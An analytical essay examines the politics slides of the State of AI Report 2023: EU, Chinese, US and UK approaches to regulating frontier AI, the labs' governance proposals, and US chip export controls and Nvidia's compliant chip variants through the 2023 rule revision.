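# The politics section of the State of AI Report 2023 and early frontier AI governance

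## The October 2023 report and its argument about AI regulation

The State of AI Report is a yearly slide deck about artificial intelligence by the investor Nathan Benaich and his venture capital firm, Air Street Capital. It began in 2018 and covers research, industry, politics and safety. Each edition ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades in a scorecard. The sixth edition, *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023), gives 17 of its 163 slides to politics. Those slides (121 to 137) describe how governments were starting to regulate the most capable AI models and how the United States and China were fighting over chips, with shorter notes on how AI might affect war, elections and work.

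The report came out on 12 October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT and three weeks before the British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU's AI Act was then in trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of a law. The White House had collected voluntary commitments from AI companies in July and September, which were safety promises with no penalty attached. Much of what Benaich's team described was still unresolved, and the section is most useful as a record of how well-informed people saw things at the time.

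Two terms recur in it, "foundation model" and "frontier model". A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that can be adapted to many tasks. The final EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time, as GPT-4 was in October 2023. The deck opens with two slides of definitions, but they include neither term. The omission matters because a rule for all foundation models reaches far more companies than a rule for frontier models alone.

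### Who makes the report, and with what interests

A typical slide in the politics section has a headline, a sentence or two of summary and three to five bullet points. A single slide covers both the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI. The team aims to compile "the most interesting things we've seen" and to start an informed conversation, but it doesn't state how it chooses what to include. Anyone may read the deck for free and reuse it with attribution.

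On slide 159, the team thanks 25 people by name for critical review. It doesn't list their employers or say which parts each person read, so readers can't tell whether a lawyer or former regulator reviewed the politics slides. The operation is small. In *State of AI Report*, a reference page about the series, Benaich advertised for one research assistant to work on the 2026 edition for about 30 days and up to $3,000. The duties ranged from original analysis to fact-checking and coordinating peer review.

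On the same page, Benaich calls the report independent because no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. This is a rather narrow sense of independence, since the authors declare on slide 160 of the 2023 deck that, personally or through funds, they invest in or advise companies whose work they cite. They refer readers to Air Street's portfolio for the list. Air Street invests only in AI-first companies. Its second fund had $121 million in 2022, and its third has more than $232 million, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised on the third fund.

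So the people who judged which governments were regulating AI heavily had money in companies that such rules might govern. Sometimes the overlap is specific. On slide 132 the team observes that most European fund investors still avoid defence, which Air Street lists as one of its own sectors. Such an interest seems unlikely to change a date or a sum, but it could more easily affect the choice of words, such as "especially stringent" for the EU's and China's measures on foundation models. Slide 125 offers some evidence against a simple industry bias, because there the team points out that companies could, in theory, ignore the findings of the outside evaluations they had promised the White House.

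Benaich wrote the first five editions, up to 2022, with Ian Hogarth, a fellow technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture fund Plural. On 18 June 2023 the UK Government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that Hogarth would chair a new unit to study the risks of foundation models. The unit had an initial £100 million and reported directly to the Prime Minister. By October it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. In *Welcome to State of AI Report 2023*, the essay that launched the report, Benaich (2023) explained that Hogarth had stepped back from writing because of the appointment.

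On slide 123, the team describes the taskforce as apparently "a world-first" and identifies its leader as "SOAI co-author Ian Hogarth". This discloses the connection, but the praise is still slightly awkward because it comes from a colleague who worked with Hogarth on five editions of the report.

The government treated Hogarth's conflicts of interest more strictly than the deck treats its authors'. The UK Government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI as four of his investments that fell directly within the taskforce's scope. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at a price calculated as of June 2023, so that he could not profit from any rise in their value after his appointment, and he arranged to take no personal gain from Stability AI. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security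 Institute. The register, as updated in February 2025, gives 9 December 2025 as the end date of Hogarth's term as its chair.

Benaich has been the report's sole official author since 2023, though four people signed the closing slide of that year's deck. Othmane Sebbouh, a doctoral student in machine learning, was working on the report for the third time. Corina Gurau, a former scientist at the self-driving company Wayve, and Alex Chalmers were new. Chalmers came from the advisory firm Milltown Partners, where he advised technology companies, including AI labs. The team does not state what that advice was about or who drafted the politics slides, but his background is relevant to slide 127, which covers the labs' own proposals for regulation.

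### Two ways to sort the governments

The State of AI Report 2023 begins the politics part of its executive summary (slide 8) by claiming that the world "has divided into clear regulatory camps". It opens the politics section (slide 122) with the same idea, stating that after years of speculation about divergence, regulatory approaches are stabilising into a handful of distinct types.

It then sorts them twice, by different criteria. Slide 122 has three headings: reliance on existing laws, new legislation specific to AI, and bans on particular services, with ChatGPT as the example. The next three slides sort governments by how much regulation they want. Slide 123 covers the "light-touch" approach, slide 124 "wide-ranging legislation" and slide 125 "hybrid models". Bans get no slide of their own, and the hybrid category has no counterpart on slide 122.

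In the table below, the middle column places each government by what the team writes about it on slides 123 to 125.

| Government | Under the headings of slide 122 | On slides 123 to 125 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, India | Existing laws | Light-touch |
| EU, China | AI-specific legislation | Wide-ranging |
| United States | Existing laws federally, AI-specific laws in some states | Hybrid |
| Canada | AI-specific legislation | Hybrid |

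The choice of scheme changes how Canada and the United States are classified, but not the UK, India, the EU or China. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was a slimmed-down version of the EU's law. It would have banned some applications and regulated only those it classed as "high-risk", with an existing department to enforce it. Canada therefore belongs with the EU if countries are grouped by legal instrument, but in the middle if they are grouped by how heavy the regulation is. Critics attacked the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The United States is hybrid because the federal government relied on voluntary commitments and technical guidance while individual states passed laws of their own. The "hybrid" category thus combines a country with a moderate national bill and one with hardly any national law and varying state laws, which have little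 in common except that neither fits another category.

On the same day, in the newsletter Air Street Press (2023), Benaich arranged the approaches a third way, on a single scale from light-touch to highly restrictive. This is probably the most natural reading of slides 123 to 125, but it loses a distinction that slide 122 preserves. China and the EU were both pursuing wide-ranging, AI-specific rules, so a scale of strictness puts them side by side without showing that they were strict about different things. The team notes that the Chinese rules included censorship requirements and barred anonymous accounts.

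The team's own slides show that these camps were less settled than the word "stabilise" suggests. The UK had dropped "light-touch" from its vocabulary and was presenting itself as the home of the AI safety debate. India's digital minister had told parliament that existing rules could absorb the risks, but the ministry then indicated that forthcoming legislation might cover some AI harms. The team concludes that it is "unclear if these approaches will survive", which is hard to reconcile with calling this camp stable. The EU's law had no final text, and the national AI law that the team expected from China had no published details. Benaich writes more carefully in a later summary on the report's website that governments in October 2023 "were still choosing" how to regulate the new systems.

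In the headline of slide 122, the team asks whether the world had reached "peak" regulatory divergence. The word "peak" implies that governments would later move closer together. The slides show only weak signs of this, with the British and Indian governments reconsidering their approaches. The team mostly describes governments choosing different positions, and those differences could be permanent.

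### Global governance, the labs and the chip conflict

The team sees much less progress on international rules than on national ones. Slide 126 lists the efforts under way. The EU and the US were drafting a joint, non-binding code of conduct. The G7 had agreed to create the "Hiroshima AI process", a joint effort on generative AI with the OECD and another intergovernmental body, the Global Partnership on AI. The UN had opened a consultation in August ahead of a summit in 2024, and the British summit was due in November with China among the guests. More ambitious proposals, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the physics laboratory CERN, "remain confined to academic papers for the moment", the team writes.

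The next slide contradicts that last remark. In it, OpenAI argues that the world will eventually need an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to audit and enforce. The remark is correct if it means that no government had adopted such a scheme.

Slide 127 makes the section's boldest claim, that "the largest labs are trying to fill the vacuum" because governments struggle to form shared positions. The report cites one industry initiative and three policy proposals as evidence. The initiative is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft founded to promote responsible development and share knowledge with policymakers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, toured the world's capitals in May and June 2023 and proposed independent audits and licences for powerful models. Anthropic outlined a mix of legislation, auditing and internal controls.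 Mustafa Suleyman of the AI company Inflection and the political analyst Ian Bremmer designed a three-tier structure for global governance.

A company that asks for a licensing regime is trying to shape the rules, perhaps in its own favour, but it is not acting as the regulator. Slide 145, in the safety section, offers better evidence for the vacuum claim. It describes Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, a rule written by the company and not by a government, under which Anthropic undertook to pause development if its safety measures failed to keep up with its models' capabilities.

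The causal part of the claim is even weaker, because the slides show only that the labs made their proposals in the same months as the governments' slow talks. The vacuum also existed only between states, since by the team's own account legislators in the EU and China were busy.

Slides 128 to 130 cover chips. In late 2022 the US imposed export controls on advanced chips for China and the tools to make them. Export controls require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad, and they usually apply above a performance threshold, such as a given chip speed. In the team's view, Washington had moved from slowing Chinese technology to trying to degrade China's capabilities. The report adds that the US had got Japan and the Netherlands to join it, while Beijing's response "remains scrambled".

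In the launch essay, Benaich connects the chip conflict to the trouble with global governance, a link that none of these three slides makes. He writes that many of the proposed global models would need long-standing rivals to cooperate while they are locked in the chip wars. The politics section's argument depends on this link, so a reader who has only the slides must infer it. The rivalry also explains the slow international talks better than any difference in regulatory philosophy does. Britain and the EU could sign the same code of conduct while disagreeing about legislation, but a shared US-Chinese inspectorate for advanced AI would have meant opening up the technology that the US was trying to deny China.

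The remaining slides cover public computing capacity, defence start-ups, AI in the war in Ukraine, AI-generated material in elections, complaints of political bias in ChatGPT, experiments with public input, and the risk to jobs.

### How TIME presented the report

Many people probably met the argument through the press. *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year* (Perrigo, 2023), written for TIME on the eve of the report's publication, opened by reporting a "lack of concrete progress" by governments toward regulating AI that year. The phrase comes from Benaich's launch essay, where it referred only to progress "towards global governance". Without that qualifier, Perrigo's sentence contradicts slide 124 of the report, where the team describes the EU and China as "leading the pack" in new AI-specific legislation, with China's rules on generative AI already made.

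The article's next paragraph is closer to the original. There, Perrigo mentions a lack of global consensus and says the developers of cutting-edge systems are "making a push to shape norms", as on slide 127. But the article's summary line also gives the unqualified version, and some readers see only that line.

Perrigo also listed six of the report's forecasts for the coming year. Five are among the ten on slide 157, but the slide does not include the sixth, which was that problems with enforcing and interpreting the EU's AI Act would keep it from becoming a widely adopted model. Perhaps TIME worked from an earlier draft.

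## Rules and promises in the EU, China, the US and the UK on 12 October 2023

Of these four governments, only China had binding national rules for generative AI in force on 12 October 2023. The EU had three competing versions of a proposed law, the United States had a list of promises from companies, and Britain had a policy paper and a new research unit. The State of AI Report mostly names the right institutions and documents on slides 123 to 127, but it is less reliable about whom a rule would bind and sometimes about whether a proposal had become a rule.

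### Three versions of the EU's AI Act

An EU law of this kind starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each decide what they want to change. The trilogue follows, and both must approve the resulting text before it becomes law.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Council adopted its position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Members then sent the proposal back to committee for negotiation, according to Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) noted that there were now three versions of the Act.

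Only Parliament's version had detailed duties for foundation models. The law blog Inside Privacy, in *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, called them perhaps the most significant change from the other two drafts. In the press release *General Approach on AI Act*, the Council of the EU (2022) said that some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose AI, but only after an implementing act specified how. That act would first need a consultation and an impact assessment, so under the Council's version, OpenAI's duties would still have been unclear in October 2023.

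Parliament put its duties in a new Article 28b. Under the text that the European Parliament adopted, the provider of a foundation model would, before releasing it, have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets that it had examined for suitability and bias;
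- achieve appropriate levels of performance, safety and cybersecurity, assessed by methods such as evaluation with independent experts;
- design the model so that its energy use could be measured, and reduce that use once technical standards existed;
- write documentation for companies building on the model, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

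Providers of generative AI would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated, build in adequate safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

Article 28b had no size threshold. Parliament defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold", but it gave no number and did not use the term in that article. The maker of a small foundation model would therefore have had the same list of duties as OpenAI. Parliament exempted many open-source AI components from the Act but expressly excluded foundation models from the exemption. Parliament's official summary omits that exception, as does the EUbusiness news report *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI* (2023).

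The State of AI Report 2023 says on slide 124 that all commercial providers of foundation models "are subject to special requirements". Of its four examples, only the first, risk assessment, would have applied to every provider. The other three are the extra duties for generative AI.

The present tense is a bigger problem, because it presents Parliament's negotiating position as the content of the Act. The team mentions that the Act was entering its closing stages, so a careful reader could guess that the text might change, but the slide doesn't indicate that these requirements came from Parliament alone. By July the negotiators had reached political agreement on the less controversial topics, such as technical standards and the duties of those who provide or use high-risk systems, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). Foundation models were still in dispute that autumn. The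 description of the EU's measures as "especially stringent" also depends on Parliament's position, because the Council's text would have left the details for later.

### China's three sets of rules

The State of AI Report 2023 covers China's existing rules in a single bullet point, which gets their order wrong. It suggests that rules on recommender systems and generative AI updated an earlier regulation on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated or AI-edited media, but the recommender rules were the oldest of the three.

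| Rules | In force from | What they cover | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter, dispatch or generate | Algorithm registration; a right to switch off personalised recommendations |
| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | AI-generated or edited text, sound, images, video and virtual scenes | Identity checks; labels on AI content |
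| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Duties on training data; responsibility for what the model produces |

Each set of rules builds on the one before. The generative AI measures, which AGORA published in translation as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), refer providers to the deep synthesis rules for labelling and to the recommendation rules for registration. A company with a public chatbot had to comply with all three sets.

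On paper, registration under the recommendation rules was closer to a notification than to a licence. In the English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster (*Translation*, 2022), the rules required a provider to report the type of algorithm, its field of use and the results of a self-assessment, among other things, within ten working days of starting a service. If the file was complete, the regulator had 30 working days to register it and issue a number, which the provider then had to display.

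Services had to register and undergo a security assessment if they had "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people socially. The State of AI Report 2023 is slightly wrong to say that developers in general must register and that only those able to influence public opinion face an assessment. The error may matter little, since a chatbot open to everybody could easily meet such a vague test.

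It is harder to tell what a security assessment involved, because the rules mostly refer to other state provisions. The deep synthesis rules, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), required an assessment for tools that edit faces or voices, or that generate material touching on national security or the nation's image. But companies could do the assessment themselves instead of hiring a professional body.

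China's rules were much more specific about content. Deep synthesis providers had to review both what users typed and what the system produced, and verify users' real identities before letting them publish through the service. Generative AI had to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that incited subversion or harmed the nation's image. A provider that found illegal output had to stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. The State of AI Report 2023 accurately mentions "censorship requirements", but it attaches them to the deep synthesis rules and so understates how far the newest measures went.

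Regulators had also relaxed the generative AI measures before finalising them. The April draft required models to be "accurate and true", Leone de Castris reported at the time in *International trends in AI governance*. The final version requires providers only to take effective measures to improve the accuracy of their training data, according to the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. The final version also exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public.

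Because of this exemption, the team's phrase about stringent measures "around foundation models" doesn't describe China well. Parliament's Article 28b covered the model itself, whoever used it, while the Chinese measures covered services to the public, including those offered through a programming interface. A Chinese company could train a very large model and use it internally without being subject to them. The fines were also small. Under the recommendation rules they ran from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or very roughly $1,400 to $14,000, so the power to suspend a service was probably the more serious threat.

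Government agencies had issued all three sets of rules, so none was legislation in the strict sense. Seven agencies jointly issued the generative AI rules, according to the Library of Congress (2023) in *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*. A national AI law would have to go through the legislature, and the team writes that one was expected "later this year".

The likely basis is the yearly legislative work plan that China's cabinet, the State Council (2023), released on 6 June. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023), the State Council planned to prepare a draft AI law and submit it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The Standing Committee would then review the draft before any vote, as Feng explained in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*. The plan set no specific timeline, according to TechNode's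 *China includes AI law in this year's legislative work plan* (2023).

The Standing Committee, not the cabinet, controlled that last stage, and it had its own plan for the year, finalised on 14 April, according to NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023). So there was good evidence that a draft law was coming in 2023, but not that it would be passed that year. The team was right that the government had released no details. The only full text in circulation was an unofficial August "model law" by scholars, available in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023).

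### What the companies promised the White House

The United States had no comparable rules. The State of AI Report 2023 predicts on slide 125 that Congress is unlikely to pass a federal AI law soon. This must mean a general law, because Congress had already passed many narrower ones that mention AI. The Stanford AI Index counts 23 from 2016 to 2023, more than in any other country it covers, and members proposed another 181 AI-related bills in 2023. The slide's summary of state law also includes New York's rule on AI in hiring, which was in fact passed by New York City.

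In place of a general law, the White House had promises. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection made theirs on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September. The July companies undertook to:

- have people inside and outside the company try to make new models misbehave before release ("red-teaming");
- share information about risks with governments and with each other;
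- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways to show users that audio or images are AI-generated, such as watermarks;
- publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them;
- give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
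- build AI that helps with large problems such as disease and climate change.

Some of these items are easier to check than others. For example, it is much easier to tell whether a company has published a report on a new model than whether it has given "priority" to research on bias. Where the July document referred to particular models, it meant only those more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4.

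The team objects that the promises do not specify who the outside evaluators would be and that a company could "theoretically ignore their findings". Both points are correct. The July document mentions independent experts but does not name any or say how a company should choose them, and no company promised to delay a release because of what they found. The promised reports offered some protection, since a company that ignored a serious finding would in principle have to publish its test results, but it could withhold details it thought dangerous to disclose. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, which might cover a broken public promise, though the case would have been uncertain.

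The team could have made the first objection to the EU as well, because Article 28b mentions independent experts only as one example of an appropriate method and doesn't name them. But a European regulator could have challenged a company's choice of methods, while the White House had not assigned anyone to do this.

### The labs' own proposals

The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced it on 26 July, five days after the first promises to the White House. One of those promises was to create or join a forum for shared safety standards, so the labs seem to have set up the Forum at least partly to keep that promise, and not only to fill a gap in regulation. The Forum still had no director on 12 October.

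Altman's proposals for licences and audits went further. In May he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. Later that month, OpenAI proposed an international authority and argued that models below a significant threshold should be exempt from licences and audits.

That threshold is the main difference between Altman's proposal and Article 28b. His proposal would have been stricter than Parliament's above the threshold, because only his required licences, but it would have exempted most developers. It would also have applied mainly to systems that did not exist yet. He was less enthusiastic about the AI Act, which was still being negotiated. In London in May he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had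 no plans to leave.

### Britain's move toward frontier safety

The British government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. It proposed no new regulator and no immediate legislation, though ministers kept open the option of later requiring regulators to take the principles into account. Slide 123 of the State of AI Report summarises the policy fairly. One example of this approach came in September, when the Competition and Markets Authority proposed its own principles for competition and consumer protection in AI markets, as the Stanford AI Index records.

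This approach did little to address the risks of the most powerful models, which don't fall within any single regulator's field. In April the government announced the funding for the taskforce that Hogarth would later lead. In June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety. By then, less than three months after the white paper, he was presenting the country as a future home of global AI safety regulation.

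The team writes that Britain "secured a special agreement" for this access. That description is generous, because the government published no terms setting out which models the labs would share, how long before release, or what would happen if the taskforce found something dangerous. Outsiders could not tell whether the labs had any enforceable obligations to Britain. The team raises much the same objection to the White House promises two slides later, but not here, where the beneficiary is the unit run by the report's former co-author.

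The taskforce still had a budget and technical staff to examine frontier models, which the other governments' plans lacked. Without such staff, a government with access to the models would have had to rely largely on the companies' own test results.

Sunak had also announced the summit in June, and by October it was set for 1 and 2 November. The government limited it to frontier AI and focused on the dangers of deliberate misuse and loss of human control over advanced systems. In September it confirmed that it had invited China. The State of AI Report's short account on slide 126 is accurate.

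### Other international plans

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI process in May, so the slide's statement that the group "will create" it is slightly out of date. On 7 September, the G7's digital ministers agreed to develop guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. Like the planned code between the EU and the US, the G7 code would be voluntary.

The slide also describes three bodies as "global regulators" that could serve as models. Only the International Atomic Energy Agency polices states, by sending inspectors to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published research for governments, and CERN runs a shared physics laboratory. An AI body modelled on the climate panel or CERN would require far less from its members, because they would not have to let foreign inspectors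 in.

Like OpenAI, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the inspection model. He said in June that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but noted that only member states could create it. Suleyman and Bremmer, whose plan appears on slide 127, combined several models. They wanted a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a body to keep the United States and China out of an AI arms race, and a third body to contain crises as financial authorities try to contain bank failures. By October 2023, none of these proposals had become a draft treaty.

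## Export controls on AI chips, from October 2022 to December 2026

When the State of AI Report 2023 came out, the United States had for a year required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Unlike the promises to the White House, this rule was law, but it was easy to design around. Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia, the dominant maker of such chips, was openly offering China a chip that did not need a licence.

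### How the 2022 rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, argued that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Anyone shipping a listed chip to China needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse. The rule also covered chipmaking tools, supercomputers and the help Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China.

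The rule listed a chip only if it passed both of these tests:

- it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory;
- its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.

The score multiplied a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processed, because chips run faster with shorter numbers. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. Exporters had to exclude gains from "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and can double a chip's advertised speed.

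The A100 was then one of Nvidia's main chips for training large models. Nvidia's data sheet (2021) lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the chip's score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its NVLink connection to neighbouring chips carries 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 therefore exceeded the processing limit by 4% and met the connection limit exactly.

The A800 had the same 312 trillion operations per second and the same score as the A100. Its NVLink ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide to Lenovo's server parts, calls this the only difference between the two chips. The A800's separate connection to the server added 64 gigabytes per second, for a total of 464. That was too low to meet the connection test, so the new entry on the control list did not cover the A800.

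The connection test made some sense. Engineers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves the chips waiting. But cutting the connection speed by a third doesn't slow training by a third, because good enough software lets the chips calculate and communicate at the same time.

Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that Nvidia had confirmed the A800 on 8 November. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. This mattered because the rule also covered chips that users could reprogram to reach the limit.

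### The report on chips, allies and China's response

The State of AI Report 2023 covers these events on slide 82 and adds the H800, a similar variant of Nvidia's newer H100. Intel had made a version of its Gaudi 2 chip for China, and AMD intended to do something similar. China had historically accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and companies such as ByteDance and Baidu had ordered more than $1 billion worth of A800s and H800s. The slide dates the ban to late August 2022, when the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences for the A100 and H100. The general rule came six weeks later.

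Slide 128 covers export controls by American allies. Japan had restricted equipment for making less advanced chips as well as the newest ones. The Netherlands had widened its restrictions on deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the licence lapse in 2019 after American pressure, and ASML never shipped the machine. The allied controls mattered because American rules on finished chips would achieve less if Chinese factories could buy the tools to make their own.

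Slide 129 lists China's countermeasures. In May 2023 Beijing barred operators of important infrastructure from using chips from the American company Micron, a fairly small supplier in China. It then required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some semiconductors. It also blocked Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of the chipmaker Tower by withholding approval. The US immediately rejected a Chinese proposal to link access to semiconductors to progress on climate pledges.

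The State of AI Report 2023 underestimated China's leverage when it argued that China could tighten its restrictions on metal exports only so far before it hurt its own exporters. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which carmakers and defence companies need for magnets, and the United States made concessions on trade and technology in the talks that followed.

### Was Huawei's chip a breakthrough?

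In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC used a 7-nanometre process, the most advanced yet seen from a Chinese company. ("7-nanometre" is now a label for a generation of manufacturing, not a measurement.) Some commentators took the phone as proof that the controls had failed.

On slide 130 Benaich's team gives four reasons for caution:

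- 7 nanometres was no longer state of the art, and SMIC was still about five years behind the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC;
- SMIC could have used deep ultraviolet machines that it already owned;
- without better machines, it might find 5 nanometres harder;
- the US doubted that China could make the chip in large numbers.

The first three have held up well. Huawei's next flagship phone, released in late 2024, still used a 7-nanometre processor. Its successor in late 2025 used a processor made with an improved SMIC process, but the analysis firm TechInsights found that its circuits were still less dense than those TSMC and Samsung made at 5 nanometres. TSMC had been mass-producing 5-nanometre chips since 2020, so the gap was no smaller than in 2023. SMIC had to use older machines that print fine patterns in several passes, which raises costs and makes errors more likely.

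The doubt about volume was wrong for phones, since Huawei sold millions of the Mate 60 series. It was more reasonable for AI chips, which are several times larger, so a single defect ruins more silicon. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but his figure is less than half of the 500,000 H100s that Nvidia expected to ship in 2023, according to slide 79 of the State of AI Report.

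Huawei partly made up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system, which links 384 AI processors, can compete with Nvidia's large systems but uses much more electricity. So the report was right not to call the phone a breakthrough, although SMIC was a more useful supplier to Huawei than the doubts about scale on the slide suggested.

### The revision of October 2023

Mondaq noted that the US government released a revised rule on 17 October 2023. This was five days after the State of AI Report came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test, so a chip could now need a licence because of its processing performance alone. The rule's "total processing performance" measure is essentially the old score renamed, with clearer instructions for calculating it. "Performance density" is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting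 only the area made with modern transistor designs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put a data centre chip in the strictest category if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. For a second category of less powerful chips, a company could notify the bureau and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence. The minimum for this category was a total processing performance of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

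Dropping the connection test was enough to catch the A800 and H800, even without the density threshold. The A800's score of 4,992 already exceeded the limit of 4,800, and the H800's was more than three times the limit. Officials, however, said that the density threshold would capture both chips, Export Compliance Daily reported.

The density threshold targeted a different workaround, in which a company buys many small chips that together match a restricted one. For example, a chip that scores 1,700 and measures 250 square millimetres has a density of 6.8, which puts it in the strictest category. If its designer spreads the same performance over 600 square millimetres, the density drops to 2.8 and the chip escapes both categories, but it costs more to make.

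The table applies both rules to four Nvidia chips. The H20 came later, as Nvidia's answer to the 2023 rule.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | about 19 | Not controlled | Controlled |
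| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | about 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but the US government told Nvidia to stop shipping the A800 and H800 weeks earlier. Lenovo withdrew its A800 products on 26 October.

The bureau also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It asked cloud providers and others to suggest further rules to address the use of data centres abroad.

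### The argument over performance thresholds

In Air Street's *State of AI* newsletter of 5 November 2023, Benaich, Chalmers and Gurau concluded that any performance threshold puts regulators in "permanent catch-up mode" because the market adapts. They made the same criticism of the training-compute threshold in President Biden's new executive order on AI.

Nvidia's H20 chip has a processing score of about 2,370, just under the 2023 rule's threshold of 2,400, and its performance density is below the threshold of 3.2. Because the rule had dropped the connection test, Nvidia could also give the H20 a faster chip-to-chip connection than the A100 had. The H20 was much slower than an H100 at the calculations needed for training, but the rule set no limit on memory speed, and the H20's fast memory made it good at running finished models.

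Yet the same newsletter says there were "clear signs that the current regime was effective", because China's biggest memory chipmaker had been forced to raise billions. The company's difficulties had much more to do with restrictions on manufacturing equipment than with the performance of Nvidia's chips. The example is therefore evidence that the equipment controls worked, but it doesn't support the chip thresholds that the newsletter criticised.

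There is a good case for thresholds, though. Controlling chips by their use would fail if sellers could not find out what buyers do with them. In 2022 the bureau argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made this especially difficult to find out. With a threshold, a company can check a product's data sheet against the limit without judging the buyer's intentions. Companies had complained that even the 2022 calculation was ambiguous, and the bureau promised "clear, objective criteria" in its revision. A list of named products would be simpler still, but Nvidia could get round it by releasing a product with a new name.

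The A800 escaped the 2022 rule because the rule covered only chips that met two criteria at once, a flaw the government took a year to correct. Its escape therefore does not show that every threshold fails. A threshold probably works best when a chip can get under it only by giving up the performance that worries the government. The A800 gave up too little, while the H20 gave up a lot of performance for training models but much less for running them, which became the more important use as companies deployed AI widely.

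### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

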